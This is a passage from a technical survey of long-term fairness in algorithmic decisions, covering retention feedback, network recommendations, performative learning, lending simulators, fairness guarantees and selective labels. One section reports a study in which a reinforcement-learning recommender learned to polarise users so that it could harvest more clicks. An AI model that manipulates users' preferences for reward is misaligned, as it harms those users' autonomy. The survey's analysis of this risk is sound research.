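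A gap can grow even if the groups start out equal. For example, suppose a service must choose one setting for everyone, and the ideal setting is −1 for group A and 1 for group B. Each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, and the retention rate is e to the power of minus the loss. With equal numbers of users, the setting with the lowest average loss is 0, where every user's loss is 1 and each group keeps about 37 percent of its users per round. If chance gives B slightly more users, the setting moves towards 1, and B keeps a larger share of its users than A does. A small lead grows by about 10 percent per round at first. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the only other settings where the process can settle favour one group.

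Their remedy changes what the model minimises by ignoring losses below a threshold and squaring the amount by which the others exceed it. Training then concentrates on the users with the worst service, without needing to know anyone's group. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training rapidly lost accuracy on one of them after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the new method kept its accuracy at about 80 percent.

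The researchers also asked crowd workers to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. Some tweets were in African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulated user base. Among workers who retyped those tweets, the share who said they would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with the new method. If retention stayed constant, that increase would double the group's long-run size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number of newcomers per round. But the workers only answered a survey, and the researchers simulated the departures. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for loans, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

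### When networks grow

In a social network, members can fall behind without leaving. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulates a service that suggests people to connect with. The simulation had 1,000 members, 65 percent of them from a majority group, and ran for 2,500 steps. Members with larger networks asked for suggestions more often and accepted more of them. Members were also more likely to connect if they had mutual connections or similar traits.

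The average majority member started with 30 percent more connections than the average minority member. Without a fairness rule, this lead grew to 60 percent, and the majority received 75.5 percent of the exposure. Demographic parity reduced the majority's exposure to 66.3 percent, close to its share of members. This slowed the growth of the gap in network size but didn't stop it, and the average minority member gained only about two more connections than without the rule. Parity controlled how often people appeared as suggestions, but majority members were still more likely to gain a connection when they appeared.

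A second rule equalised the expected number of connections people gained by appearing as suggestions. This slowed the gap's growth further but did not stop it, because majority members still asked for suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw.

Akpinar and colleagues explain the result with a simpler model of a growing network. At each step a newcomer arrives, and the service suggests an existing member with probability proportional to that member's number of connections. The newcomer accepts or asks for another suggestion. Suppose 35 percent of newcomers belong to the minority, and everyone accepts a suggestion from their own group with probability 0.7 and from the other group with probability 0.3. In the long run, the average majority member has 13 percent more connections than the average minority member. If the service first picks a group in proportion to its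 size, so that exposure is equal, the difference is still 8 percent.

These long-run figures do not depend on the starting network, whereas in the Pólya urn early luck had a permanent effect. Closing the starting gap once would therefore have no lasting effect in this model, because people's preference for their own group would reopen it.

### When people respond to the policy

People may also change how often they apply when a lender changes its policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two goals for such settings. A performatively stable policy has the highest return for the population it has produced, while a performatively optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is evaluated on the population it would produce.

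Hu and Zhang's method retrains until the policy stops changing, so it searches for a stable policy, which may not be the most profitable one. Suppose a lender that approves a share x of its applicants earns x − x² per applicant, because each further approval is riskier. If the lender treats the number of applicants as fixed, its best choice is x = 0.5. Now suppose the number of applicants is 100x, since people apply more when approval is more likely. The policy x = 0.5 earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, and it is stable because the lender can't earn more from the same applicants by changing x. The optimal policy, x = 2/3, earns 14.8, but it is not stable because the lender could earn 16.7 by cutting x to 0.5, until applications fell.

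Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, developed an algorithm that aims for the optimal one. An ordinary policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

A × ∇log π(a | s),

averaged over many steps. Here A is the advantage, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the effect of a small change in the policy's parameters. The performative version also counts the policy's effects on the transitions P and the reward r:

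A × (∇log π(a | s) + ∇log P(s′ | s, a)) + ∇r(s, a).

In the lending example, the extra terms include the applicants the lender gains by approving more people. To calculate these terms, the algorithm needs a model of how people respond.

Basu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a gridworld, a small simulated board. It reached an average return of about 18, while a method that aims for stability stayed near zero. Their theoretical guarantee is loose because, in the case they work out in most detail, it allows the policy to fall short of the optimum by as much as the return from earning the maximum reward forever.

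### The Eutopia lending simulator

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this algorithm to study lending when decisions affect both wealth and applications. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the algorithm. Their simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth estimated from an American income dataset. The men start $13,200 wealthier on average.

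Loans average about $30,000. A repaid loan raises the borrower's wealth by 17 percent of the loan, or about $5,100, and a default leaves it unchanged. The lender earns 18 percent interest on a repaid loan and loses the full amount on a default, so on average it profits only from people whose risk of default is below 15.3 percent. Each person's risk lies between 5 and 25 percent and never changes.

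In the simulation, the number of applications from a group depends on its wealth and its past approvals. If men's average wealth is 10 percent above the overall average and women's is 10 percent below, men's basic application rate is 50 percent higher. Each approval also encourages more applications from the same group, but this effect almost disappears within 3.5 units of time, and the simulation runs for 300,000. Refusals have no direct effect. The lasting feedback therefore comes from wealth, because loans make a group richer, which leads it to apply more.

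Scores alone are not a Markov state here, because two groups with the same scores can apply at different rates. Palit and colleagues argue that adding application rates to the state would not solve the problem, because a lender can't observe them. But in the simulator, the learners receive each group's current application rate.

The researchers compared the performative algorithm with an ordinary policy-gradient learner. They trained each for 1,000 episodes, then deployed it for 3,000 more while it kept learning, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. Some learners had a penalty on the wealth gap between men and women, and others on unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants (equality of opportunity). The table gives the final gap in thousands of dollars, with the standard deviation across seeds where the paper reports it. Profit is a percentage of what the performative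 learner earned with no fairness target.

| Learner | Penalty on | Weight of penalty | Wealth gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performative | Wealth gap | Fixed | 46.5 ± 82 | 66% |
| Performative | Wealth gap | Adjusted during training | 71.9 ± 298 | 17% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | Wealth gap | Adjusted during training | 745 ± 1,288 | 5% |
| Soft actor-critic | Wealth gap | Adjusted during training | 8 | 70% |
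| Performative | Unequal approval | Adjusted during training | 1,087 ± 332 | 99% |
| Performative | Nothing | None | 1,181 ± 110 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues highlight that the performative learner had a gap of 46.5, compared with 745 for the ordinary learner. But the performative learner used a fixed penalty weight, while the ordinary learner adjusted its weight with a Lagrange multiplier. When both adjusted their weights, the performative learner still had a much smaller gap, 71.9, but its profit fell to about a sixth of the maximum.

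The averages also hide large gaps in individual runs. If men lead by 100 in wealth in one run and women lead by 100 in another, averaging each group's wealth across the two runs gives a gap of zero. For the performative learner with an adjusted weight, the gap between the groups' average wealth was 71.9, but the gaps in the individual runs averaged 252.

Soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm that does not model people's response, had a gap of only 8 and made more profit than either performative learner with the same target. Palit and colleagues discount this result because the algorithm learned much the same cut-off under most targets and gave more loans to wealthier people. But the performative learner with a fixed weight spread loans only slightly more evenly within each group, so the results don't show that a lender has to model people's response to keep the gap small.

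The performative learner had other advantages over the ordinary one. It practised in a simulator where wealth carried over from one episode to the next, while the ordinary learner's practice simulator reset wealth each time. It also calculated its updates with a simplified copy of the simulator's dynamics, and a real bank has no such copy of its customers' behaviour.

The results for equality of opportunity show more clearly how equal decisions can leave some people with few or no loans. The performative learner soon met this target, and the penalty fell almost to zero. But men started wealthier and applied more, so they received more loans, became wealthier and applied even more. By the end, they had made four times as many applications as women and received an average of 318 loans each, compared with 80 for women. In three versions of the target, 24 to 26 percent of men and 15 to 21 percent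 of women never received a loan. With the fixed penalty on the wealth gap, only 1 percent of each group never received one.

Palit and colleagues chose the response rule themselves, and its strength has a large effect. When they halved both the encouragement from an approval and the wealth gained from a repaid loan, the average gap in separate runs for the performative learner with an adjusted weight fell from 252 to 96. When they doubled both, it rose to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. The assumption that defaults cost borrowers nothing also favours generous lending. In Liu and colleagues' model, some of the same loans could lower a group's scores.

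### When people adapt to the cut-off

Applicants in Eutopia change how often they apply, but they don't try to look more creditworthy. Gohar and colleagues note that relatively few studies of long-term fairness include such strategic behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also leave it out. Their transition probabilities reflect people's effort, its cost and the support they receive, but don't change when the cut-off moves.

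An applicant with a score of 620 might pay off debts to reach a cut-off of 650 but give up if it were 750. Lowering the cut-off could make people just below it try harder, while people who now pass easily might try less. Other applicants might move debts to a relative before applying, which raises their score without making them more likely to repay. If members of B can do this more easily than members of A, the same score no longer indicates the same risk in both groups, and a policy could close the gap in scores without closing the gap in ability to repay.

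### When recommendations change tastes

A recommender can also make later clicks easier to win by changing what people want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, worry that a policy may learn to shift users' opinions for this reason. In their simulation of a service that recommends political content, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to polarise users early and then recommend content that matched their new views.

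Suppose a viewer clicks on half of a varied set of videos. The same viewer clicks on only 40 percent of partisan videos at first, but on 80 percent after watching ten of them. With a discount factor γ, showing only partisan videos has the higher return if

0.4 + 0.4γ¹⁰ > 0.5,

which is true when γ is above about 0.87. A policy with γ = 0.8 would keep showing varied videos, and one with γ = 0.9 would polarise the viewer. No one has to design the policy to do this, because the reward counts only clicks. A limit on the exposure of popular videos would not prevent it either, since partisan videos can be obscure.

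One reply is that the simulated users were easy to influence. If it took 30 videos instead of ten to change the viewer's tastes, polarising the viewer would no longer increase the recommender's discounted reward at γ = 0.9. A simulation can't establish how quickly real viewers' tastes change.

Another reply is to make the policy short-sighted. With γ = 0, it gains nothing from future changes in taste, though it may still cause them by accident. But it also can't plan for fairness over many rounds. A performative learner, by contrast, counts its effect on people as a source of reward, so it could learn to polarise them more directly. Basu and colleagues give recommenders that shift users' preferences as an example of a performative setting.

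A service could instead penalise changes in taste. It would need to estimate how tastes would have changed without its recommendations, and to separate changes in taste from other causes of changing clicks, such as videos losing their appeal with age. It would also have to decide which changes are acceptable. Xia and colleagues' recommender deliberately steers users towards long-tail videos to make recommendations fairer, and a penalty on every change in taste would work against that steering.

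## What do the mathematical guarantees promise?

A fairness guarantee is a theorem that the disparity stays within a stated bound if people respond as the model assumes. The bound may apply to every decision, to a total over many rounds, or only to the state the population approaches in the long run. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average disparity over many hypothetical runs of the system, while a guarantee with high probability holds in all but a small share of runs. Some theorems require full knowledge of the dynamics, and others let the system learn them.

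*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) applies a fairness rule to every decision a system makes, even while it is still learning. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the total fairness violation. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) aims for a policy that makes the population fair in the limit. The table compares these results with the constrained MDP and with an extension of Wen and colleagues' method to unknown dynamics.

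| Result | What it bounds | How surely | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP | Total disparity, usually discounted | In expectation | The dynamics |
| Jabbari and colleagues | Every decision, including during learning | With high probability | The list of states, but not the dynamics |
| Wen and colleagues | Disparity of every policy used, including during learning | With high probability | A policy that is fair under cautious assumptions |
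| Yin and colleagues | Sum of violations over all episodes | With high probability | Features that make the dynamics linear |
| Rateike and colleagues | Disparity in the limit | Certain, for a very large population | The dynamics, which must never change |

### A limit on the expected total

If cₜ is the size of the disparity in round t, whichever group it favours, a constrained MDP can require

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

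Opposite disparities can't cancel here, but the rule still allows large disparities in individual rounds. With γ = 0.9, a disparity of 5 percentage points in every round gives a discounted total of 0.5, so a lender that considers 5 points acceptable might set d = 0.5. A policy could then reach that limit with a disparity of 50 points in the first round and treat the groups equally from then on. It could also treat the groups equally for 22 rounds and then keep a disparity of 50 points forever, because discounting reduces the total from those later rounds to 0.49.

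The expectation can also hide bad runs. Suppose the disparity is zero throughout nine runs out of ten and 50 points in every round of the tenth. The total in the tenth run is 5, ten times the limit, but the average over all the runs is 0.5, equal to the limit. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative total has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its mean, so violations this large can't be more frequent than in this example. Unlike a simulator, which can average over thousands of runs, a real population goes through only one.

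The calculation also relies on the model being right about rounds far in the future. Suppose the model predicts no disparity under some policy, but omits a 2 percent chance per round of moving permanently into a state with a 50-point disparity. The true expected total is then 0.76, which exceeds the limit, although the first few rounds would probably match the prediction.

### Fairness in every decision

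Jabbari and colleagues wanted to protect the people a system meets while it is still learning, such as the applicants a firm turns down before it knows whom to hire. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their rule is

if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′),

where P(a) is the probability that the system chooses a. In hiring, the actions could be different groups of applicants to recruit from. The firm may not favour a group that has less long-run value to it, and must choose equally valuable groups equally often. The rule has to hold in every state and every round, with high probability. A firm that doesn't yet know which group is better therefore has to choose at random.

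The paper shows how long this can take with a chain of n states. In each state, the learner can go right to the next state or left back to the start. Every state except the last gives a reward of 0.5, and the last gives either 0.5 or 1. Until a fair learner reaches the last state, it can't determine whether going right is better than going left, so it has to choose between them with equal probability at every step. With 20 states, it has to go right 19 times in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. With 30 states, it takes about a billion. An unrestricted learner could reach the end of the 20-state chain in 19 steps. If the last state's reward turns out to be 0.5, a fair learner has to keep choosing at random forever.

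In general, the time needed to come close to the best return can grow as kⁿ, where k is the number of actions and n is the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some optimal policy always satisfies the fairness rule, so the delay comes entirely from having to be fair before knowing which actions are better.

They consider two ways to relax the rule. One, approximate-choice fairness, lets the system choose a worse action with a probability at most α higher than that of a better one. With α = 0.1, it could go right with probability 0.55. That cuts the average time in the 20-state chain to about 190,000 steps, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

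Approximate-action fairness instead lets the system favour a worse action if the difference in long-run reward is at most α. This helps in long chains, because discounting makes distant rewards matter less. For example, suppose a chain has 100 states, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and only the last reward is unknown. The system can move straight through the first 62 states, where turning back would lower expected return by less than 0.1. Only in the next 37 does it have to choose between moving forward and turning back with equal probability. It then needs about 9 trillion steps on average to reach the last state, compared with about 10³⁰ under the exact rule.

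Under this second relaxation, the learning time no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of states. It still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the system looks, and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their algorithm, Fair-E³, takes random sequences of actions from each state until it can estimate the value of every action there. After that, it chooses only among actions whose estimated value is close to the best. For 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and accuracies of 0.1, the main terms of its bound on learning time multiply to at least 10²⁹ steps. They did not try to minimize this bound, but it is far too large for a firm to use to predict when its learning period would end.

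The rule requires fairly little. A firm may favour group A whenever A is better and choose at random whenever B is better, which Jabbari and colleagues call a kind of "conditional discrimination". The rule also measures merit by the firm's own return, so if past discrimination has made group A less profitable to hire, the firm may avoid A permanently. If the firm's records omit something that affects later performance, such as training that only some recruits receive, the firm can become confident that the wrong group is better.

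Wen and colleagues show that it is possible to maintain fairness between groups during learning while losing much less reward. Their method starts from a policy that is fair under conservative assumptions about the dynamics, and keeps the disparity within a limit ε throughout, with high probability. Over N episodes, the total reward lost grows no faster than N to the power 2/3, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But they measure this loss against the best policy whose disparity is at most ε/4. A lender that allows a gap of 8 points would therefore be compared with the best policy under a 2-point limit, which may earn considerably less than the best under an 8-point limit. If the assumptions about the dynamics are not conservative enough, the starting policy may itself be unfair.

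### A total that grows more slowly than time

Yin and colleagues allow some unfairness during learning and limit how much of it accumulates. In their setting, the state is the whole population, described by the joint distribution of features, qualifications and group membership. The action is a classifier, such as a separate cut-off for each group. The decision-maker chooses a policy at the start of each of K episodes, which last H steps each. Each step has a disparity between 0 and 1, and the violation is the amount by which the expected total disparity for an episode exceeds a set limit.

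Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates the future reward and future fairness of possible actions. It adds a bonus to the estimates for actions it has seldom tried, so that it explores them, and updates a Lagrange multiplier after each episode. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

total reward lost ≤ C₁√K and total violation ≤ C₂√K.

The reward lost is the difference from the best policy that meets the fairness limit. Dividing the second bound by K shows that the average violation per episode is at most C₂/√K. If C₂ were 20, the bounds would be:

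| Episodes | Total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

Halving the average takes four times as many episodes. The total may still grow without limit, and the people who apply during the first hundred episodes don't benefit from the later improvement.

Good episodes can also offset bad ones in the sum. Suppose the limit is a total disparity of 10 per episode. If the total is 20 in one episode and 0 in the next, the violations are +10 and −10, which add up to zero. Counting only the positive violations would prevent this, but the theorem doesn't bound that sum.

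The size of C₂ matters as much as the square root. C₂ is proportional to H²√(d³), where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. For episodes of 12 monthly steps and five features, C₂ is about 1,600 if the other factors in the bound are taken as 1. The violation can never exceed 12 in a 12-step episode, so the theorem gives no new information until 1,600/√K falls below 12. That takes about 18,000 episodes, each a year long.

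The algorithm did much better in practice than this bound suggests. In one simulation by Yin and colleagues, both the loss and the disparity fell over about 2,000 iterations. They also tested R-TD3, a deep-learning method that has no such guarantee and puts more weight on fairness as an episode goes on. When the aim was to equalise the groups' qualification rates, both methods brought the rates together, but R-TD3 had the lower average loss, so the guarantee is a poor guide to which method will work better in a simulation.

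The proof assumes that the transition probabilities, the reward and the disparity are all weighted sums of the d features, and that some policy can meet the fairness limit by some margin. In the experiments, a neural network estimated suitable features beforehand, so linearity held only approximately. If the linear approximation is poor, more data won't remove the error, and the average violation can level off above zero. The decision-maker must also observe the whole state, including how many people in each group are qualified, but a lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

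The reward lost in each episode is measured against the best policy from that episode's starting state. If one episode leaves the population worse off and the next starts from there, the bound does not count that damage as a loss in the second episode. If the damage is so great that no policy can meet the fairness limit, the proof no longer applies.

A similar guarantee exists for systems that repeatedly choose which of several options to serve. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2023) requires each option to receive a minimum share of service in the long run. It bounds both the reward lost and how far service falls short of those minimums while the system learns the dynamics. The proof assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at least as fast as Cρᵗ after t steps, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. The value of ρ matters a great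 deal in practice, because the starting state's influence can last a long time when ρ is close to 1.

### A population that becomes fair in the limit

Rateike and colleagues use the dynamics to work out where a fixed policy would eventually lead. Under such a policy, each group's scores follow a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next score depend only on the current one. A distribution of scores is stationary if it stays the same from one round to the next. If people can get from any score to any other, and the chain has no regular cycle, the distribution of each group's scores approaches a single stationary distribution wherever it starts.

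The method searches for a policy that earns the most profit once scores have settled, while keeping disparity at that point below a chosen limit. The policy may treat people with the same score differently if they belong to different groups. If no solution exists, no other learning method can reach and maintain a stationary state that meets the same target under the same dynamics. The lender can find this out before making any decisions. This conclusion is stronger than Tang and colleagues' impossibility result for tier balancing, which concerns a single round.

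A chain with two states shows how long the promised limit can take to arrive. In each round, people in the lower state move up with probability u, and people in the upper state move down with probability v. If xₜ is the share of people in the upper state, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − v)xₜ + u(1 − xₜ) = u + (1 − u − v)xₜ.

The share stops changing at x\* = u/(u + v). Subtracting x\* from both sides and repeating the step t times gives

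xₜ − x\* = (1 − u − v)ᵗ(x₀ − x\*).

With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the limit is 67 percent. Each round leaves 70 percent of the deviation, so about 3 percent of the initial deviation remains after ten rounds. With u = 0.02 and v = 0.01, the limit is still 67 percent, but each round leaves 97 percent of the deviation, so about 74 percent of the initial deviation remains after ten rounds.

Now suppose that 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B start in the upper state, and that both groups have the same transition probabilities. The gap between them, in percentage points, shrinks as follows:

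| Round | u = 0.2, v = 0.1 | u = 0.02, v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 16.3 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | 8.9 |

The convergence theorem gives the same guarantee for both populations. In the slow population, however, if each round is a year, members of A who start work at 25 face a gap that averages about 18 points over the next 40 years and is still almost 9 points when they retire.

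Rounds can also last much longer than a year. Rateike and colleagues note that common datasets record reoffending over two years, that students usually graduate three to six years after admission, and that loans can run for 30 years. They argue that these delays favor a fixed policy, because a system that learns from its own decisions could update only once every several years. But the delays also postpone the fair limit. In their lending simulation, the two groups' chances of getting a loan ended up close together but differed widely during the first 20 rounds, which would last 40 years if each round took two.

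The simulated scores also moved unusually freely. In each round, a person in any of the four score categories had at least a 1 in 30 chance of moving to any other, even from the lowest to the highest. This assumption alone ensures that at most about 6 percent of an initial deviation remains after 20 rounds, whatever the policy. Real credit scores may change much more slowly.

One-off help also lasts longer in populations that converge more slowly. Rateike and colleagues distinguish measures that change people's current scores, such as a single subsidy, from measures that change the transition probabilities. Only the second kind can change the limit. In the two-state example, raising u from 0.02 to 0.04 would raise the limit from 67 to 80 percent, while a single subsidy would leave it at 67. But a subsidy that lifts people into the upper state would still have 74 percent of its initial effect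 after ten rounds in the slow population, compared with 3 percent in the fast one.

If the estimated dynamics are wrong, the population may settle in an unfair state. Rateike and colleagues tested this with simulated bail decisions based on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants. They aimed for a difference of at most 0.01 between Black and white defendants' chances of bail, among people who would not be rearrested within two years. The policy reached a difference of 0.009 with the true dynamics, but 0.070 with dynamics estimated from simulated past decisions about 5,278 people. Its utility was almost the same (0.0489 and 0.0486), so a court that monitored only utility would not have noticed the problem. Updating the policy with new data over ten rounds reduced the difference to 0.010, but doing so gives up the advantage of a fixed policy.

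Slow populations are also more sensitive to such errors. If v is really 0.02 instead of 0.01, the limit in the slow example is 50 percent, not 67. The same one-point error in the fast example lowers the limit only from 67 to 65 percent. In the slow population, the error would change the share in the upper state by less than one percentage point in the first year, so the lender could easily miss it.

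The theorem also requires that the dynamics never change. If they do, the lender has to estimate them again and find a new policy, which Rateike and colleagues consider workable as long as changes are slow. In the slow population, a change in the economy every ten years would move the limit long before group A came close to it.

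## What if the outcomes of rejected people are never seen?

A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome the lender wants to predict. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it depends only on acceptance rates, but equality of opportunity also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank accepts 40 of 100 applicants and 36 of them repay. The bank can't tell from its records how many of the other 60 would have repaid. If none would have, it accepted every qualified applicant, but if all would have, it accepted only 36 of 96, or 37.5 percent.

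Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that starts with a fixed cut-off, fits a model to the repayments it sees, and then lends according to the model. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless however much data the bank collected. They also prove that a bank that starts out too strict never finds the best policy if it corrects its rule only after seeing mistakes, because it can't see when it has wrongly rejected someone.

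A model also looks better than it is when a bank tests it only on people the bank accepted. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), such a test suggested a default rate of about 1.4 percent among the applicants the model would approve. Among new applicants, the rate was about 21 percent.

### Equality among accepted people

Most methods for long-term fairness assume that the decision-maker sees every outcome, and most research on selective labels assumes that the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, drop both assumptions. They consider equality of opportunity and two other fairness measures. Qualification parity requires the same share of qualified people in each group. Accuracy parity requires the same share of correct decisions in each group, where a correct decision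 means accepting someone who would repay or rejecting someone who would default.

They prove that, for all three measures, zero disparity among accepted people does not imply zero disparity in the whole population. For equality of opportunity, the disparity among accepted people is always zero. If a bank accepts 10 percent of group A's qualified applicants and 90 percent of group B's, the acceptance rate for qualified applicants, calculated only from the people it accepted, is still 100 percent in both groups.

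Qualification parity can fail in a similar way. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 80 of 100 in group B would repay a loan. If the bank lends to 20 people from each group and 18 of each 20 repay, the groups look equally qualified, although the true gap is 30 percentage points.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender can instead train a model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, and combine these predictions with the known outcomes of borrowers. Let r be a group's rejection rate, and let e be the predicted repayment rate among its rejected members minus the true one. Prediction errors affect only rejected people, so the group's apparent share of qualified people is the true share plus r × e. The difference between the groups is therefore

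observed disparity = true disparity + (r_A e_A − r_B e_B).

Equally accurate predictions for both groups are not enough to remove the bias. Suppose the lender rejects 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B, and the model understates repayment by 10 points in both:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 74% | 70% | +4 points |
| Effect of prediction errors | −6 points | −2 points | −4 points |
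| Appear qualified | 68% | 68% | 0 |

The lender rejects the better-qualified group three times as often as the other group but sees no difference in qualification between them. If the model instead overstated repayment by 10 points, the bias would be +4, and a true gap of 4 points against A would be estimated as zero.

For accuracy parity, the bias has the opposite sign, because predicting that a rejected applicant would have defaulted makes the rejection look correct. For equality of opportunity, prediction errors change the number of people who count as qualified. If 36 of A's 40 borrowers repay, the lender calculates that it accepted 36 of 68 qualified people, or 53 percent, when the true figure is 36 of 74, or 49 percent. An algorithm that minimises the observed disparity can therefore learn to reject people in a way that hides the true disparity behind prediction errors.

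### Limiting the hidden error

The true disparity can't exceed the sum of the sizes of the observed disparity and the bias from prediction errors, so keeping each within ω/2 keeps the true disparity within a tolerance ω. For a tolerance of 5 points, that limit is 2.5 points, and the 4-point bias in the example exceeds it.

The lender can't measure this bias directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom the lender accepted at some point. They give more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects, a version of the correction that recommenders apply to clicks. If the lender has used policies π₁ to π_K so far, the weight of an accepted person with features x is proportional to

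(1 − π_K(x)) / [1 − (1 − π₁(x)) × … × (1 − π_K(x))].

The numerator is the chance that the latest policy rejects such a person. The denominator is the chance that at least one policy so far would have accepted them. Suppose each of three policies accepts 10 percent of low scorers and 90 percent of high scorers. An accepted low scorer counts 33 times as much as an accepted high scorer. With the latest policy alone, they would count 81 times as much. Combining the policies therefore makes the estimate less dependent on a few unusual borrowers.

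Since errors in the two groups may not cancel, the final condition adds their sizes:

r_A|e_A| + r_B|e_B| ≤ ω/2,

with an upper limit from statistical theory in place of each unknown error. In the example, the sum is 8 points and the limit is 2.5. The lender could meet the condition by reducing the prediction errors from 10 points to about 3, or by rejecting so few people that the two rejection rates add up to 25 percent.

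The statistical limit is too loose to guarantee much in practice. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a limit of more than 40 points at 95 percent confidence for a simple model with about ten inputs and 10,000 accepted people per group, even if accepted and rejected people have identical features. Reducing the limit to 3 points would take about 20 million accepted people per group. The theorem as printed also limits only how far the model overstates repayment, so it would not rule out the understatement in the example. A matching limit on understatement should be possible.

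Like the weighting of clicks, this method fails if some kinds of people never had a chance of acceptance, or if past decisions depended on unrecorded information. If a loan officer approved a few low scorers after learning that they had wealthy relatives, those borrowers' repayments would make other low scorers look safer than they are. When decision-makers such as judges may see information missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, meaning a range of answers that fit the data, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

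### An algorithm that learns by accepting more people

Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, adds three things to PPO. It lowers the advantage when the observed disparity exceeds ω/2, much as A-PPO does. It trains the prediction model on weighted data from accepted people. It also penalises policies that produce large weights, with a heavier penalty for groups that the policy rejects more often. Weights are large for the kinds of people that the lender usually rejects and has hardly ever accepted, so the penalty encourages the policy to explore by accepting some of them.

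The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations. In one, a lender sees scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. In the others, a court decides whether to grant bail and a school selects students for an exam course. The table shows the average true disparity, with the reward gained or lost in brackets. One version of A-PPO had access to the true disparity, while the other fairness methods shown measured disparity only among accepted people. The semi-random version of SELLF rejects anyone whose probability of acceptance is below 25 percent and randomly accepts or rejects everyone else according to the policy's probabilities.

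| Learner | Lending (equality of opportunity) | Bail (accuracy parity) | School (qualification parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.38 (+625) | 0.09 (−1) | 0.15 (+220) |
| A-PPO, accepted people only | 0.37 (+627) | 0.06 (−161) | 0.14 (+203) |
| ELBERT-PO, accepted people only | 0.30 (+630) | 0.12 (−242) | 0.18 (+211) |
| A-PPO, true disparity | 0.05 (+157) | 0.08 (−80) | 0.12 (+69) |
| SELLF | 0.03 (+246) | 0.05 (−9) | 0.12 (+132) |
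| SELLF, semi-random | 0.05 (+326) | 0.02 (−44) | 0.14 (+158) |

In the lending test, A-PPO without the true disparity behaved like plain PPO because the observed disparity was always zero. SELLF was slightly fairer than A-PPO with the true disparity and earned more. This doesn't show that SELLF recovers everything a lender would learn from seeing all outcomes, since A-PPO is a different algorithm and may use the information poorly. In the bail test, A-PPO was less fair with the true disparity than without it. The researchers trained each algorithm only once and repeated only the deployment, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

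Exploration helped, but too much of it made the true disparity worse. In a lending test with accuracy parity, the largest weight for the disadvantaged group rose above 150 without a penalty on weights. A moderate penalty brought the observed disparity close to the true one. Doubling the penalty produced the highest true disparity of any setting, because the policy accepted too many people who would default. Even the tuned version of SELLF had a disparity of 0.07 on this measure, compared with 0.04 for plain PPO.

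Other results depended more on the setting than on missing outcomes. When the target in the lending test was qualification parity, every algorithm ended with a disparity of 0.42, even the one that could see the true disparity, because lending had little effect on the gap in qualification. When the target in the bail test was equality of opportunity, FOCOPS, a general constrained algorithm, reached a disparity of zero by denying bail to everyone.

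### Can better predictions replace exploration?

A lender could try to infer the missing outcomes without accepting more applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this with data from an online lender, including loans it had approved at random. Their best method labels some rejected applicants with a model's predictions and trains a new model on the larger dataset. It lowered the average default rate among applicants the model would approve from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. Reweighting past borrowers lowered it only to 23.5 percent, and several other methods did worse than ignoring rejected applicants.

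Inferred outcomes were more useful for judging a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues used existing scores to estimate how likely each rejected applicant was to default, drew possible outcomes from those estimates many times, and averaged the results. For a standard measure of how well a model ranks applicants by risk, this reduced the error in estimated performance from 0.123 to 0.011. Reweighting did no better on that measure than ignoring rejected applicants. The randomly approved loans allowed the researchers to tell which estimates were right.

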